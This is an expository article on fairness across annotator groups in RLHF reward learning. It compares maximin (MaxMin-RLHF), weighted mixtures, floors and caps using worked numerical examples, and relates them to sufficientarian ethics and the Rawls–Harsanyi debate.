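# Sufficiency thresholds and satisfaction caps as alternatives to maximin in reward learning

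## Groups, learned rewards and the rule of helping the worst-off

In reward learning, a sufficiency threshold is a minimum score that a trained model has to reach with every group of people it serves. A satisfaction cap is a score above which pleasing a group further counts for nothing. Both are alternatives to maximin, the rule that puts all effort into whichever group is worst off. A drawback of maximin is that a group that is very hard to satisfy stays worst off almost whatever the model does, so it keeps receiving the effort. Thresholds and caps aim only for "enough", much like sufficientarianism, the ethical view that what matters is everyone having enough. Their effect on a language model depends on where the scores come from.

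### From comparisons to a trained model

A language model learns first from large amounts of text and then, usually, from examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the stage that follows, developers show people two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better, since most people find that easier than writing an ideal answer. From these choices the developers fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. The usual link between the numbers and the choices is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. For responses y₁ and y₂ to one prompt, with rewards r(y₁) and r(y₂),

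P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If two options have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. An option whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has a 95% chance. Fitting means finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable.

The formula contains only the difference between rewards, so adding 100 to the reward of every response changes no predicted choice. This is why Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, stress that comparisons can identify only reward differences. A reward model is "not an absolute measurement device" (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026), and its zero is arbitrary for each prompt. This matters for a floor, which is a claim about an absolute level.

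Developers then train the policy, meaning the language model itself, seen as a rule that assigns probabilities to responses. They look for the policy π that maximizes

E[r(y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) term measures how far the policy's probabilities have drifted from those of a reference model, usually the same model before this stage, and τ sets how strongly the objective penalizes that drift. Because the learned reward is imperfect, optimizing it without a penalty will produce responses that score well without being good. In the exact solution, π(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/τ). This multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows with its reward, so a small change in reward makes a small change in the policy.

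### Why a single reward favours the majority

This procedure does not record who made each comparison. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) show in *MaxMin-RLHF* that the best-fitting single reward model then reproduces the average of the groups' preference probabilities, weighted by each group's share of the data.

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues, without measuring it, that if 60% of annotators like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats, the trained model will favour directness. The exact solution above shows how strongly, assuming that the reference model is evenly split between the two styles and every annotator always picks the one they prefer. With τ = 1, the policy answers directly 60% of the time, which matches the annotators' split. With a lighter penalty of τ = 0.1, it does so 98% of the time.

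The reference model can add further bias. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) considers a reference that favours one of two responses by 99 to 1 and warns that penalized training can then discard minority opinions entirely. With that reference and τ = 1, the same formula raises the rarer response only from 1% to about 1.5%, even if a 60% majority prefers it.

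Chakraborty and colleagues also measured the fitting stage, using GPT-4 to simulate annotators from two groups with different tastes. When the groups supplied equal amounts of data, a single reward model predicted the eventual minority's choices with an accuracy of 0.704. At a ratio of ten to one, this fell to 0.42, while accuracy for the majority rose from 0.668 to 0.716. In a choice between two responses, 0.42 is worse than chance. The majority can dominate even when annotators are not careless. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, report the same problem in a controlled setting without noise. Learning the different preference patterns separately raised overall accuracy there from 46.9% to 67.9% and narrowed the gap between the best- and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points.

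Pooling comparisons can also hide a compromise. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, give the example of three responses worth 1, ½ and 0 to half the population and 0, ½ and 1 to the other half. The pooled comparisons split evenly on every pair, so the three responses look equally good. Separate reward models for each half show that only the middle response gives everyone ½.

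A provider can fit a separate reward model to each group and, if it knows which group a user belongs to, serve different answers to different groups. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, tested this with people's real ratings of four coffees and comparisons simulated from those ratings. They scored each policy by dividing the best average satisfaction achievable with one fixed mix of options by the satisfaction the policy delivered, so a score of 1 matches that benchmark and higher scores are worse. The worst-served group's score was 1.08 with separate reward models and 1.28 with a method that ignored groups. If a single policy has to serve everyone, someone must decide how to combine the groups' rewards, and no amount of data can determine that choice.

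### Total reward, maximin, floors and caps

The reward of group g, written V_g, is the expected score that the policy's responses receive from the reward model fitted to that group's preferences.

| Term | Formula |
|---|---|
| Total reward | choose π to maximize Σ V_g |
| Maximin | choose π to maximize min V_g, the lowest group reward |
| Floor f_g | require V_g ≥ f_g for every group |
| Cap c_g | count min(V_g, c_g) in place of V_g |
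| Shortfall s_g | s_g = max(0, f_g − V_g) |

Zhong and colleagues use the average instead of the total, which selects the same policy. They treat the average and maximin as two ends of one family of rules, with the geometric mean of the group rewards between them. Moving toward maximin gradually shifts weight to the worse off, but no rule in the family sets a level at which a group has enough.

A floor requires every group to reach a minimum but doesn't specify what the policy should do after that, so it needs a main objective beside it. A cap removes the incentive to keep improving a group that is already above it, without requiring any group to reach it. If the cap is set at the floor, group g's capped reward min(V_g, f_g) equals f_g − s_g, where s_g is the group's shortfall. Maximizing the sum of capped rewards is then the same as minimizing the sum of shortfalls.

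A set of floors is feasible if some policy can meet all of them at once. If every group has the same floor, that floor is feasible as long as it does not exceed the maximin value, the highest level that all groups can reach together.

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* that their worst-group method works equally well when the "groups" are tasks or topics, such as helpfulness and harmlessness data, rather than people. Most published tests of floors and caps use groups of this kind. These tests can show that an algorithm keeps one reward above a threshold while raising another, but they are weaker evidence about what happens when people disagree. The experiments in this section do concern preference groups, but most of those groups are simulated.

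### A three-group example

Suppose training can adjust a model in two directions, and let x be the share of the adjustment that goes to group C. Groups A and B each get a reward of 10(1−x), and C gets 2x. For example, the model might choose between two responses, where the first is worth 10 each to A and B and nothing to C, the second is worth 2 to C and nothing to A or B, and x is the probability of choosing the second.

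| x | A and B, each | C | Total | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 7.5 | 0.5 | 15.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 11 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 5 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The total is 20 − 18x, which is highest at x = 0, where the rewards are (10, 10, 0). Maximin raises x until C's reward equals A's and B's, which happens when 10(1−x) = 2x, at x = 10/12, or about 0.83. Everyone then gets about 1.67, and the total falls from 20 to 5 because A and B each lose five points for every point C gains.

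C is an extreme group because its reward rises only when the others lose a lot. The less C can gain, the more of the adjustment maximin gives it. If C's best possible reward were 0.5 instead of 2, maximin would give it 95% of the adjustment and leave every group with 0.48. Ramesh and colleagues concede that their worst-group objective may be overly conservative and may lower average performance, which falls by three quarters in this example.

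A defender of maximin can answer that splitting 20 points between two groups and giving the third nothing is also a poor result. That is fair, so the interesting policies lie between the two solutions. At x = 0.25, with a floor of 1, C has a shortfall of 0.5 while A and B keep three quarters of their best reward. Whether that is acceptable depends on what a reward of 1 means to C.

Because the example is linear and leaves out the drift penalty, its solutions jump. Maximizing the total keeps x at 0 while C's best reward is below 20 and moves x to 1 once that reward exceeds 20. The penalty would make this change gradual. On the two-response reading, with an evenly split reference model and τ = 9, maximizing the total with the penalty gives x = 0.12 instead of 0, and x would rise gradually as C's best reward increased.

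### Why a group may look extreme

The numbers for C could come about in three ways, and they call for different remedies.

C's preferences may really conflict with those of A and B. What pleases C then displeases them, as with the two halves of the population in the example by Zhong and colleagues, except that here no good compromise exists. Floors and caps make most sense in this case, because more data will not help and someone has to decide how far the trade-off should go.

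C's reward may instead be on a different scale. If it is multiplied by five, so that C gets 10x, maximin chooses x = 0.5 and everyone gets 5. If 10 is added to C's original reward for every response, C never gets less than 10, and maximin returns to x = 0. Adding this constant doesn't change any Bradley–Terry prediction, so no set of comparisons from C could show which version is right. Zhong and colleagues set the zero point by assumption. They build the same constant into every party's reward and state their guarantees only for that choice.

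The size of the unit is hardly better determined. Liu and colleagues describe models in which a reliability parameter β multiplies the reward inside the Bradley–Terry formula, with larger values for annotators whose choices track the reward more closely. Fitting a separate reward to each group without fixing β merges β with the scale of the reward. A group that chooses erratically then gets a flat reward with small values, so C's maximum of 2 might reflect haste rather than weak feeling. Very consistent choices are also a problem, because always picking the better response doesn't show how much better it is. Brodkey and colleagues show that, in the worst case, even the best method can leave average satisfaction short of the achievable level by a factor that grows like β/2, which is about five when utilities lie between 0 and 1 and β = 10.

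Finally, C's reward model may be poor. Ramesh and colleagues name imbalanced data and the difficulty of learning some groups as possible causes of gaps between groups. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) tested how scarce data affects MaxMin-RLHF, which applies maximin to separately fitted group rewards. They generated film reviews for two simulated groups and scored the results by the minority's true preferences. MaxMin-RLHF scored 0.673 when the minority made up 20% of the data and 0.590 when it made up 1%. A policy trained on the true rewards scored 0.808. Fitting part of the reward model to both groups' data together raised the score at the 1% share to 0.687. Results on grade-school mathematics problems were less consistent. The minority did worse at a 5% share than at 1%, and the shared model did worse than separate ones at 15% and 20%.

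*Rejected Dialects* (2025) found a gap for real language varieties as well. It tested 17 existing reward models on texts in African American Language and in White Mainstream English. Every model was less accurate on African American Language, by 0.04 on average, and the difference was statistically significant for 12 of them. Those models were not fitted to separate groups, so the result bears on maximin only indirectly. But if C's reward model makes similar errors, optimizing the policy harder for C's measured reward may do little for the people in C.

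For any method that stops at "enough", we therefore need to know whether it limits the share x that C can take, even when C stays dissatisfied. We also need to know where its threshold comes from, because the zero and the unit of C's reward depend partly on how the reward was fitted.

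## MaxMin-RLHF: what pure maximin does when one group is hard to please

MaxMin-RLHF applies the unmodified maximin rule to language models, so it is the natural baseline for methods that use sufficiency thresholds or satisfaction caps. Chakraborty and colleagues introduced it after proving that a single reward model must fail some groups. Their lower bound on a group's loss grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the data shrinks. Separate reward models remove that source of loss. Chakraborty and colleagues combined them using maximin, which they borrowed from social choice theory, where it is called the egalitarian rule.

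### How the method works

The policy π maximizes

min V_g − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the minimum runs over the groups and τ again sets the strength of the drift penalty. Group size does not appear in this objective. A group with 1% of the users has the same claim on the policy as a group with 99%. That protects minorities, but it also means that a small group can take most of the optimization if its reward is hard to raise.

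Developers often don't know which annotators belong together, so MaxMin-RLHF groups them using expectation–maximization. The algorithm starts with a fixed number of reward models and assigns each annotator to the model that makes all of that person's recorded choices most probable. It then refits each model to the choices of the people assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the assignments settle. Developers have to pick the number of groups beforehand, which affects who can count as worst off. If C's annotators end up in the same cluster as A's, C has no reward of its own for maximin to raise.

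MaxMin-RLHF also trains the policy in a loop. In each round, the algorithm estimates every group's reward under the current policy, then takes one step to raise the lowest reward using PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The other groups' rewards do not affect that step.

### The original experiments

Chakraborty and colleagues first tested the method on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, which they trained to write film reviews. They automatically generated preferences in which an 80% majority liked positive reviews and a 20% minority liked short ones. Training with a single reward model produced very positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted. MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were positive and short.

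The larger test used Tulu2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model from 2023, with GPT-4 simulating the annotators. It had three pairs of groups, with 30 users for training and 10 for testing in each group. The clustering step assigned every user to the correct group after four rounds. GPT-4 then compared each trained model's answers with those of the original Tulu2-7B on 50 prompts, according to each group's tastes. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each trained model won for the first and second group of each pair. The second group is the minority when the data are split 10:1.

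| Pair | MaxMin-RLHF | Single reward, equal data | Single reward, 10:1 data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.5 / 60.0 | 56.0 / 52.0 | 55.1 / 45.1 |
| 2 | 54.5 / 56.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 54.0 / 46.0 |
| 3 | 57.8 / 55.6 | 55.9 / 52.6 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

MaxMin-RLHF beats the 10:1 models by 10 to 15 points for the minority. The comparison is not quite fair, because its reward models were trained on data from an even split of users. Against the single reward model trained on equal data, the gain is 2 to 8 points for the second group and less than 2 for the first. With 50 prompts, a win rate near 55% has a standard error of about 7 points, so the smaller gains mean little individually, although all six are in the same direction.

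Neither test included a group that was hard to please. A review can easily be both positive and short, and on Tulu2-7B both groups in every pair preferred the MaxMin-RLHF model to the original. The experiments therefore show that maximin can find a good compromise that a skewed single reward misses. The mathematics is more informative about how much the other groups lose when no good compromise exists.

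### Why effort concentrates on one group

Maximin can be rewritten as a weighted sum. Give each group a weight w_g, where the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. The weighted sum Σ w_g V_g is smallest when all the weight is on the lowest reward, so maximin is the same as

max over π of min over w of Σ w_g V_g.

Maximin picks the policy that does best against the least favourable weights. If policies can be mixed, as in the three-group example, the minimax theorem lets us find those weights first. They are the weights that make the highest weighted sum any policy can achieve as low as possible.

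In the three-group example, let w be C's weight and let A and B share the remaining 1 − w. The weighted sum is then

10(1−x)(1−w) + 2xw.

For fixed weights, the best policy is either x = 0, which gives 10(1−w), or x = 1, which gives 2w. The larger of these is lowest when they are equal, at w = 10/12 = 5/6, where both are about 1.67, the maximin value. C's weight is then five times the combined weight of A and B, which exactly offsets the five points that A and B each lose for every point C gains. If C's best possible reward is m instead of 2, its weight is 10/(10+m), which rises as m falls.

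MaxMin-RLHF reaches the same balance through its updates. At x = 0.5, C has a reward of 1 and the others have 5, so every step goes to C until x passes 5/6. A and B then have the lowest reward, and one of them gets a step. If step size is proportional to how fast the chosen group's reward changes with x, a step for A moves x back five times as far as a step for C moves it forward, so C gets five of every six steps from then on.

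At any one step, then, all the weight is on a single group, but the final solution can split the weight among several. In the example, all three groups finish with 1.67, and the weight is split among them. One group has all the weight in the final solution only if it is still strictly below the others.

A strong drift penalty can cause this. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, study training with minimum levels for safety properties, not for groups of people, but their mathematics carries over. They show that once the best multipliers on the minimum levels are known, the problem reduces to ordinary training on a weighted sum of rewards. Maximin fits this pattern because it amounts to raising a common floor as far as it will go, and the least favourable weights are the multipliers on that floor. For the two-response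 version of the example, with an evenly split reference model, the exact solution is

x = σ((12w − 10)/τ).

With τ = 1, the groups still tie at x = 5/6, and C's weight is 0.97. Once τ exceeds about 1.24, the penalty stops the policy before the groups tie, and C has all the weight. With τ = 2, for example, C gets 1.46 while A and B get 2.69 each.

A group can also stay behind without any penalty. In *Equitable Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, Killian, Jain and colleagues (2023) studied how to divide a limited budget of health interventions among groups. They give a simple case against maximin in which a budget of b is worth K(b+1) to one group and ε(b+1) to another, with K very large and ε very small. If K = 100, ε = 0.01 and the total budget is 10, maximin spends everything on the second group, whose reward rises from 0.01 to 0.11. The first group gets 100 when it could have had 1,100. The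 total is far below the maximum and the outcome is still extremely unequal, so it fails even for someone who cares mainly about equality.

This case was built to make maximin look bad, and Killian and colleagues also report more favourable results. They tested maximin alongside Nash welfare, which maximizes the product of the group rewards. Across three simulated domains, their methods made outcomes three to five times more balanced than earlier methods did, with little loss of total reward. In a simulated diabetes programme, they found policies that kept 90% of the largest possible efficiency gain. Groups as extreme as those in the counterexample may be uncommon, at least in budget allocation.

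In the three-group example, Nash welfare maximizes the product of the rewards, which is proportional to (1−x)²x and highest at x = 1/3. A and B then get 6.67 each and C gets 0.67. The solution stays at x = 1/3 even if C's best possible reward is much smaller than 2, so, unlike under maximin, C cannot get a larger share by being harder to please. The weakness of Nash welfare is that the product depends on where the zero of C's reward lies, which preference comparisons cannot determine.

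### Poor results for small groups

Mukherjee and colleagues describe MaxMin-RLHF as the de facto framework for fairness between groups with different preferences. They criticize how it treats groups that are both small and worst off. Their film-review test compared it with a policy trained on the true rewards. Both used maximin, so MaxMin-RLHF's lower scores must come from errors in the learned rewards and the effect of those errors on training.

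The theory supports this. The bound on a group's estimation error shrinks with the square root of that group's data if each group has its own reward model, but with the square root of all groups' data if they share part of the model. Other things being equal, a group with 1% of the comparisons has a bound about ten times as large with separate models as with a shared one.

In the film-review test, both groups liked short reviews, so their preferences partly overlapped. The groups' preferences conflicted more in the mathematics test by Mukherjee and colleagues. Both groups gave correct answers a weight of 20%, but the majority gave the other 80% to brevity and the minority gave it to detailed, step-by-step explanation. The minority's scores under MaxMin-RLHF were as follows.

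| Minority share of data | MaxMin-RLHF | Maximin with true rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.239 | 0.415 |
| 5% | 0.137 | 0.415 |
| 10% | 0.194 | 0.415 |
| 15% | 0.317 | 0.415 |
| 20% | 0.296 | 0.415 |

At the 5% share, the minority preferred the MaxMin-RLHF answers to those of the true-reward policy in only 4.9% of comparisons. Learned rewards again did worse than true ones, but the scores don't rise steadily with the amount of data, so group size can't fully explain the gap. These comparisons also leave out the majority's scores, so we can't tell how much the majority lost for each point the minority gained. We would need that ratio to assess capture by an extreme group.

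Poor estimation and capture can also occur together, since maximin may favour a group whose reward looks flat only because its choices were erratic. Mukherjee and colleagues make the stronger claim that the worst-off group is always the one whose own ideal policy is most spread out, which in practice means the one with the flattest reward. This is true of C in the three-group example but not in general, because adding 10 to C's reward for every response leaves C's ideal policy unchanged but makes A and B the worst off.

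### Tests on survey groups

Most of the groups in these experiments were simulated. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (*APPA*, 2026) used groups from real opinion surveys, with countries in one data set and US demographic groups in the other. They trained three models of 0.6 to 3 billion parameters to state how likely each answer to a survey question was, using one set of probabilities for all groups. Each group's reward measured how close the model's probabilities came to that group's answers, as estimated by a separate predictor.

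Srewa and colleagues argue that maximin wastes information because each update optimizes for only one group. Their alternative, APPA, keeps a running average of each group's reward and gives more weight to groups that have done badly, without letting any weight fall to zero. They compared it with training on the average reward and training on the minimum.

On the country data, APPA gave Gemma-2-2B an average score of 0.861 and a score of 0.843 for the worst-served country. Training on the minimum did worse on both measures, for this model and the other two. Compared with training on the average, APPA improved the worst group's score by up to 28%. The US results were more mixed. With Qwen3-0.6B, training on the minimum reached a higher average than APPA (0.823 against 0.780). When Llama-3.2-3B ranked the answers, training on the minimum was slightly better for the worst group (0.294 against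 0.285) but had a lower average (0.434 against 0.499).

If training worked perfectly, a rule that maximizes the lowest reward could not lose to another rule on that measure, so the country results suggest a problem with the updates and not with maximin as a goal. Srewa and colleagues warn that learning can stall once the worst group improves. Another reason may be that their training procedure combines the groups' rewards separately for each response, whereas MaxMin-RLHF compares expected rewards over many responses. In the three-group example, each of the two responses is worth nothing to at least one group. The minimum is therefore 0 for both, and training on it does not push the model toward either, even though a mixture would give every group some reward.

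APPA would do little to limit an extreme group's influence. Its formula takes rewards between 0 and 1, so the rewards in the three-group example have to be divided by 10. If the running averages match the rewards at x = 0.5, C gets about 96% of the weight. The APPA experiments don't test this situation, because the worst-served country was never far below the average.

The worst-group method of Ramesh and colleagues raises a group's weight gradually as its losses build up and leaves some weight on every group. It therefore doesn't concentrate each update on one group as MaxMin-RLHF does, although Srewa and colleagues say it does. Ramesh and colleagues tested the method with Gemma-2B on survey answers from five countries. The weights grew for two countries that were behind before this stage of training, and the worst-served country did better than under ordinary training. However, the prompts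 named the country, so the model could give each country a different answer, and the groups were not competing over a single response as A, B and C are.

For small groups, the evidence for poor estimation is stronger than the evidence for capture. Capture can result from the rule itself, since it occurs in the three-group example and in the counterexample by Killian and colleagues, where all the rewards are known exactly. But none of these experiments trains a language model for a group that is truly hard to please and measures what everyone else loses. A direct test would use the true rewards, as Mukherjee and colleagues did for their best policy, then make the minority progressively harder to please and record the majority's score each time.

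### Mixing the average with the worst group

The simplest repair is to give the worst group only part of the say. Ramesh and colleagues suggest a trade-off parameter between average and worst-case performance, and they leave the question of how to set it to future work. Their method works with losses. For group rewards, a mixture of this kind can be written as

(1 − χ) · average V_g + χ · min V_g,

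where χ = 0 maximizes the average and χ = 1 is pure maximin.

In the three-group example, the average is (20 − 18x)/3, and the minimum is 2x as long as C is the worst off. Raising x therefore changes the mixture at a rate of −6(1 − χ) + 2χ = 8χ − 6. This is negative when χ is below 0.75, so the best choice is x = 0 and C gets nothing. When χ is above 0.75, the best choice is x = 5/6, the full maximin solution. At exactly 0.75, every x from 0 to 5/6 is equally good, so an intermediate policy such as x = 0.25 is never the only best choice.

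The switch happens at χ = 0.75 because C's total weight there is 5/6, the same as under maximin. C receives χ as the worst group, plus a third of the remaining 1 − χ as one of three groups in the average.

The mixture limits the pull of a very extreme group, but it does so by giving that group nothing. If C's best possible reward is m, the switch occurs at χ = (20 − m)/(20 + 2m). If a developer sets χ = 0.8, C gets the full maximin solution and takes five sixths of the adjustment when m = 2, but gets nothing when m = 1.5. A difference that small could easily come from how the reward model was fitted.

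A drift penalty makes the change gradual. With the evenly split reference model and τ = 1, x is 0.12 at χ = 0.5, 0.5 at χ = 0.75 and 0.77 at χ = 0.9. A developer could therefore choose a χ that gives C a moderate share. But χ sets how heavily the worst group's reward is weighed against the average, so the reward C gets still depends on how hard C is to please. To guarantee C a particular reward, the developer would have to choose that reward directly.

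## The sufficiency principle, and experiments in which people chose a floor

Ethics has long had a sufficiency principle, which sets a level directly, and one argument for it starts from the weaknesses of maximin. The philosopher John Rawls made maximin famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He proposed the difference principle, under which a society should allow inequalities only if they benefit its worst-off members. He argued that people would choose this principle in an "original position", in which they know how societies work but not what their own place in society will be.

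### The case against maximin

Arrow (1973) pointed out in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice* that under maximin, any benefit to the worst-off person outweighs any loss to someone better off, as long as the loss does not push the second person below the first. He thought this hard to accept, and imagined medical procedures that keep some people barely alive, with little satisfaction, and cost so much that everyone else falls into poverty. Maximin would apparently require a society to adopt them.

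Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, made the same objection with smaller cases. In one, two patients have pneumonia, and there is only enough antibiotic for one of them. The first is otherwise healthy, while the second has terminal cancer and would live a few months longer with the drug. Under maximin, the second patient gets it because he is worse off. In the other case, a very expensive treatment would slightly improve the condition of one severely disabled person, but paying for it would deprive other people of higher education. Maximin requires funding the treatment no matter how many people lose their education or how much they wanted it. Group C in the three-group example is in a similar but less extreme position to the disabled person.

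One of Rawls's replies was that he expected such conflicts to be rare, because raising the prospects of the better-off tends to raise those of the worst-off too. Arrow answered that it is easy to think of policies that help the rich and hurt the poor, such as cutting top tax rates and welfare payments together. He added that if everyone's interests did rise together, maximin and maximizing the sum of utilities would lead to the same policies. The film reviews in the MaxMin-RLHF experiments came close to this case, since one review could please both groups.

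Rawls also said that maximin was "a macro not a micro principle", meant for the basic institutions of a society and not for a doctor's choice between patients. Harsanyi replied that his cases scale up easily. For example, a national health system has to choose whether to favour the patients who would benefit most or those who are most hopelessly ill, which affects hundreds of thousands of people. He asked how many people a situation must involve before different moral principles apply.

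Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed most deeply about what people owe each other. Rawls thought that passing over the worst-off because others would benefit more treats them merely as a means. Harsanyi thought that denying someone a resource they had no prior right to is different from using them. If it did count as using them, he argued, sacrificing one person's important need to another's trivial one would be a worse case of the same wrong.

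He did accept maximin as an approximation in practical work, for example on income tax, because it needs fewer detailed comparisons of different people's utility. That advantage shrinks in reward learning, where preference comparisons do not determine the utility levels that maximin has to compare.

Harsanyi wanted to replace maximin with utilitarianism, which gives C nothing in the three-group example. His objection therefore counts against maximin but doesn't establish that a floor would be better.

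### What it means to have enough

Harry Frankfurt argued in *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987) that what matters morally is that each person has enough, and that if everyone did, it would not matter that some had more than others. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024) repeat his best-known example in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*. Ten people each need five units of food or medicine to survive, and there are forty units. If the units are shared equally, each person gets four and everyone dies, but giving five units each to eight people can save those eight. Maximin would also choose equal shares if it were applied only to the number of units each person receives.

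Frankfurt thought that people have enough money when they are content with what they have, or when it would be reasonable for them to be, and not merely when they have enough to survive.

Roger Crisp, in *Equality, Priority, and Compassion* (2003), tied the sufficiency threshold to compassion. He imagined a choice between giving fine wine to a few rich people and giving it to a much larger number who are richer still. Favouring the first group because they are worse off seems absurd, since neither group calls for compassion. Crisp gave people below the threshold absolute priority over those above it. Among people below it, a benefit matters more if it is larger, if more people receive it and if they are worse off. He made an exception for trivial benefits, which get no priority.

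In *Why Sufficiency Is Not Enough* (2007), Paula Casal separated two claims that sufficientarians often make together. The positive claim is that lifting people to the threshold is especially important, and the negative claim is that inequality above it does not matter. A floor puts the positive claim into practice. If the policy then maximizes total reward, it is also consistent with the negative claim, because the total does not depend on how reward above the floor is divided. A cap goes further than the negative claim requires, because reward above the threshold does not count at all.

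A floor is also easier to check than maximin. Hertweck and colleagues note that we can tell whether a distribution meets a sufficiency threshold by looking at that distribution alone, but to judge it by maximin we must know which other distributions were possible. An auditor could check a model against a floor without retraining it, provided the scale of the rewards is fixed.

### Three objections

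One complaint is that sufficientarians care too little about what happens above the line. With a floor of 1, every policy from x = 0.5 to x = 0.9 gives all three groups enough. The rewards are (5, 5, 1) at x = 0.5 and (1, 1, 1.8) at x = 0.9, but a rule based only on the floor ranks them equally. The usual reply is to add another principle for when everyone has enough, and Casal argued that sufficiency needs other principles beside it. Liam Shields, in *The Prospects for Sufficientarianism* (2012), weakened the negative claim instead. He argued that once people have enough, our reasons to benefit them change but do not disappear. In a reward function, this could mean that points above the line count for less than points below it.

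Critics also call the line arbitrary. Two people may be almost equally well off, but if the line falls between them, only one gets priority. Some lines have a natural place. Hertweck and colleagues describe a medicine that cures with one pill but does nothing with half a pill, so one pill is the obvious threshold. Satisfaction with a chatbot's answers probably has no such point. Contentment and compassion explain what the line is for, but they don't give a number. Developers have practical ways to pick one, but they would still need to say why that number is enough. The exact position matters less under Shields's weaker claim, because less changes at the line.

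The third objection matters most for an extreme group. If any benefit to someone below the line outweighs any benefit to someone above it, a person who stays below the line however much help they get will absorb everything the others have above it, much as under maximin. Crisp's exception for trivial benefits partly answers this by stopping the transfer when the person gains almost nothing, but it requires a second threshold for what counts as trivial. It also leaves open the case in which each benefit is worth having but the loss to the others is very large.

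### Three rules for people below the line

Sufficientarians can follow different rules when some people remain below the line, and the rule determines whether a group that can't be raised to the line can absorb all the resources. One rule maximizes the number of people above the line. Another minimizes the total shortfall. A third gives absolute priority to those below, and its strictest form always helps the lowest person first. Crisp's view is less strict, because he also counts the size of benefits and the number of people who receive them.

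The table applies these rules to the three-group example with a floor of 1. Each rule breaks ties by choosing the policy with the highest total reward. In the second half of the table, C's best possible reward is 0.5 instead of 2, so C can never reach the floor.

| C's best possible reward | Rule | x | A and B, each | C | Groups at the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | All three rules | 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
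| 0.5 | Maximize the number above | 0 | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | Minimize total shortfall | 0.9 | 1 | 0.45 | 2 |
| 0.5 | Lowest first | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0 |

If the floor is feasible, maximizing the number above it and helping the lowest first give the same result, and C gets half of the adjustment instead of the five sixths it gets under maximin. The two rules disagree once C cannot reach the floor. Maximizing the number above the floor then means giving up on C, while helping the lowest first is the same as maximin and leaves all three groups below the floor.

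Minimizing the total shortfall gives C 90% of the adjustment. Reward above the floor does not count, so A and B give up everything above 1 for any gain to C. If C's best possible reward were 0.01, C would still take 90% and would end up with 0.009. C's share stops at 90% only because a larger share would push A and B below their own floors. Raising the common floor to 3 would protect them better, reducing C's share to 70%.

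The rule that counts groups above the line has a different weakness, which is that it can cut a group off abruptly. All three floors are feasible as long as C's best possible reward is at least 1.11. C gets 90% of the adjustment at exactly that value and nothing just below it. Mixing the average reward with the worst group's reward produces the same kind of jump. Frankfurt's ten-person example makes the counting rule look good because a person with four units dies just as surely as a person with none. If partial help is worth something, the case for abandoning anyone who cannot reach the line is much weaker.

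### Expensive tastes

So far the rules have treated C's low reward as a misfortune that gives C a claim on the others. Ronald Dworkin, in *What Is Equality?* (1981), questioned whether every shortfall in satisfaction creates such a claim. He imagined someone who deliberately develops a taste for luxuries and then needs more money than other people to be equally satisfied. A rule that equalizes satisfaction would have to give this person the extra money. Dworkin thought that people should bear the cost of tastes they identify with, and he proposed equalizing resources instead. He considered a craving more like a disability if the person would rather be without it. G. A. Cohen replied in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice* (1989) that people often can't help having expensive tastes, and that those who can't may deserve compensation.

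A learned reward cannot settle this question, because it measures how strongly people's choices favour some responses over others, but not why. Suppose one group needs answers without tables because its members use screen readers, while another wants every answer in verse. Both groups could have low rewards that are hard to raise, but the first has the stronger claim under both Dworkin's view and Cohen's. A developer who gives both groups the same floor treats the second group's preference as a need.

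### Experiments on choosing a principle

Rawls and Harsanyi both reasoned about what people would choose if they did not know their own position. Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey (1987), in *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice*, put the question to experimental subjects. Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, describe the full series of experiments, which used students at universities in Manitoba, Maryland, Florida and Warsaw. The experiments were about income, not a model's rewards.

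The experimenters offered four principles for judging a distribution of income:

- maximize the lowest income, as Rawls proposed;
- maximize the average income;
- maximize the average, provided that no income falls below a floor;
- maximize the average, provided that the gap between the highest and lowest incomes stays within a limit.

Subjects practised on a set of four distributions, each with five income classes. The averages below assume that the five classes are equally large.

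| Distribution | Lowest income | Highest income | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12,000 | $32,000 | $21,600 |
| 2 | $13,000 | $28,000 | $20,000 |
| 3 | $14,000 | $31,000 | $21,200 |
| 4 | $15,000 | $21,000 | $18,200 |

Maximin selects distribution 4, and the highest average selects distribution 1. A floor of $13,000 or $14,000 selects distribution 3, and a limit of $15,000 on the gap selects distribution 2. Moving from distribution 1 to distribution 3 raises the lowest income by $2,000 and lowers the average by $400. Moving from distribution 3 to distribution 4 raises the lowest income by another $1,000 and lowers the average by another $3,000.

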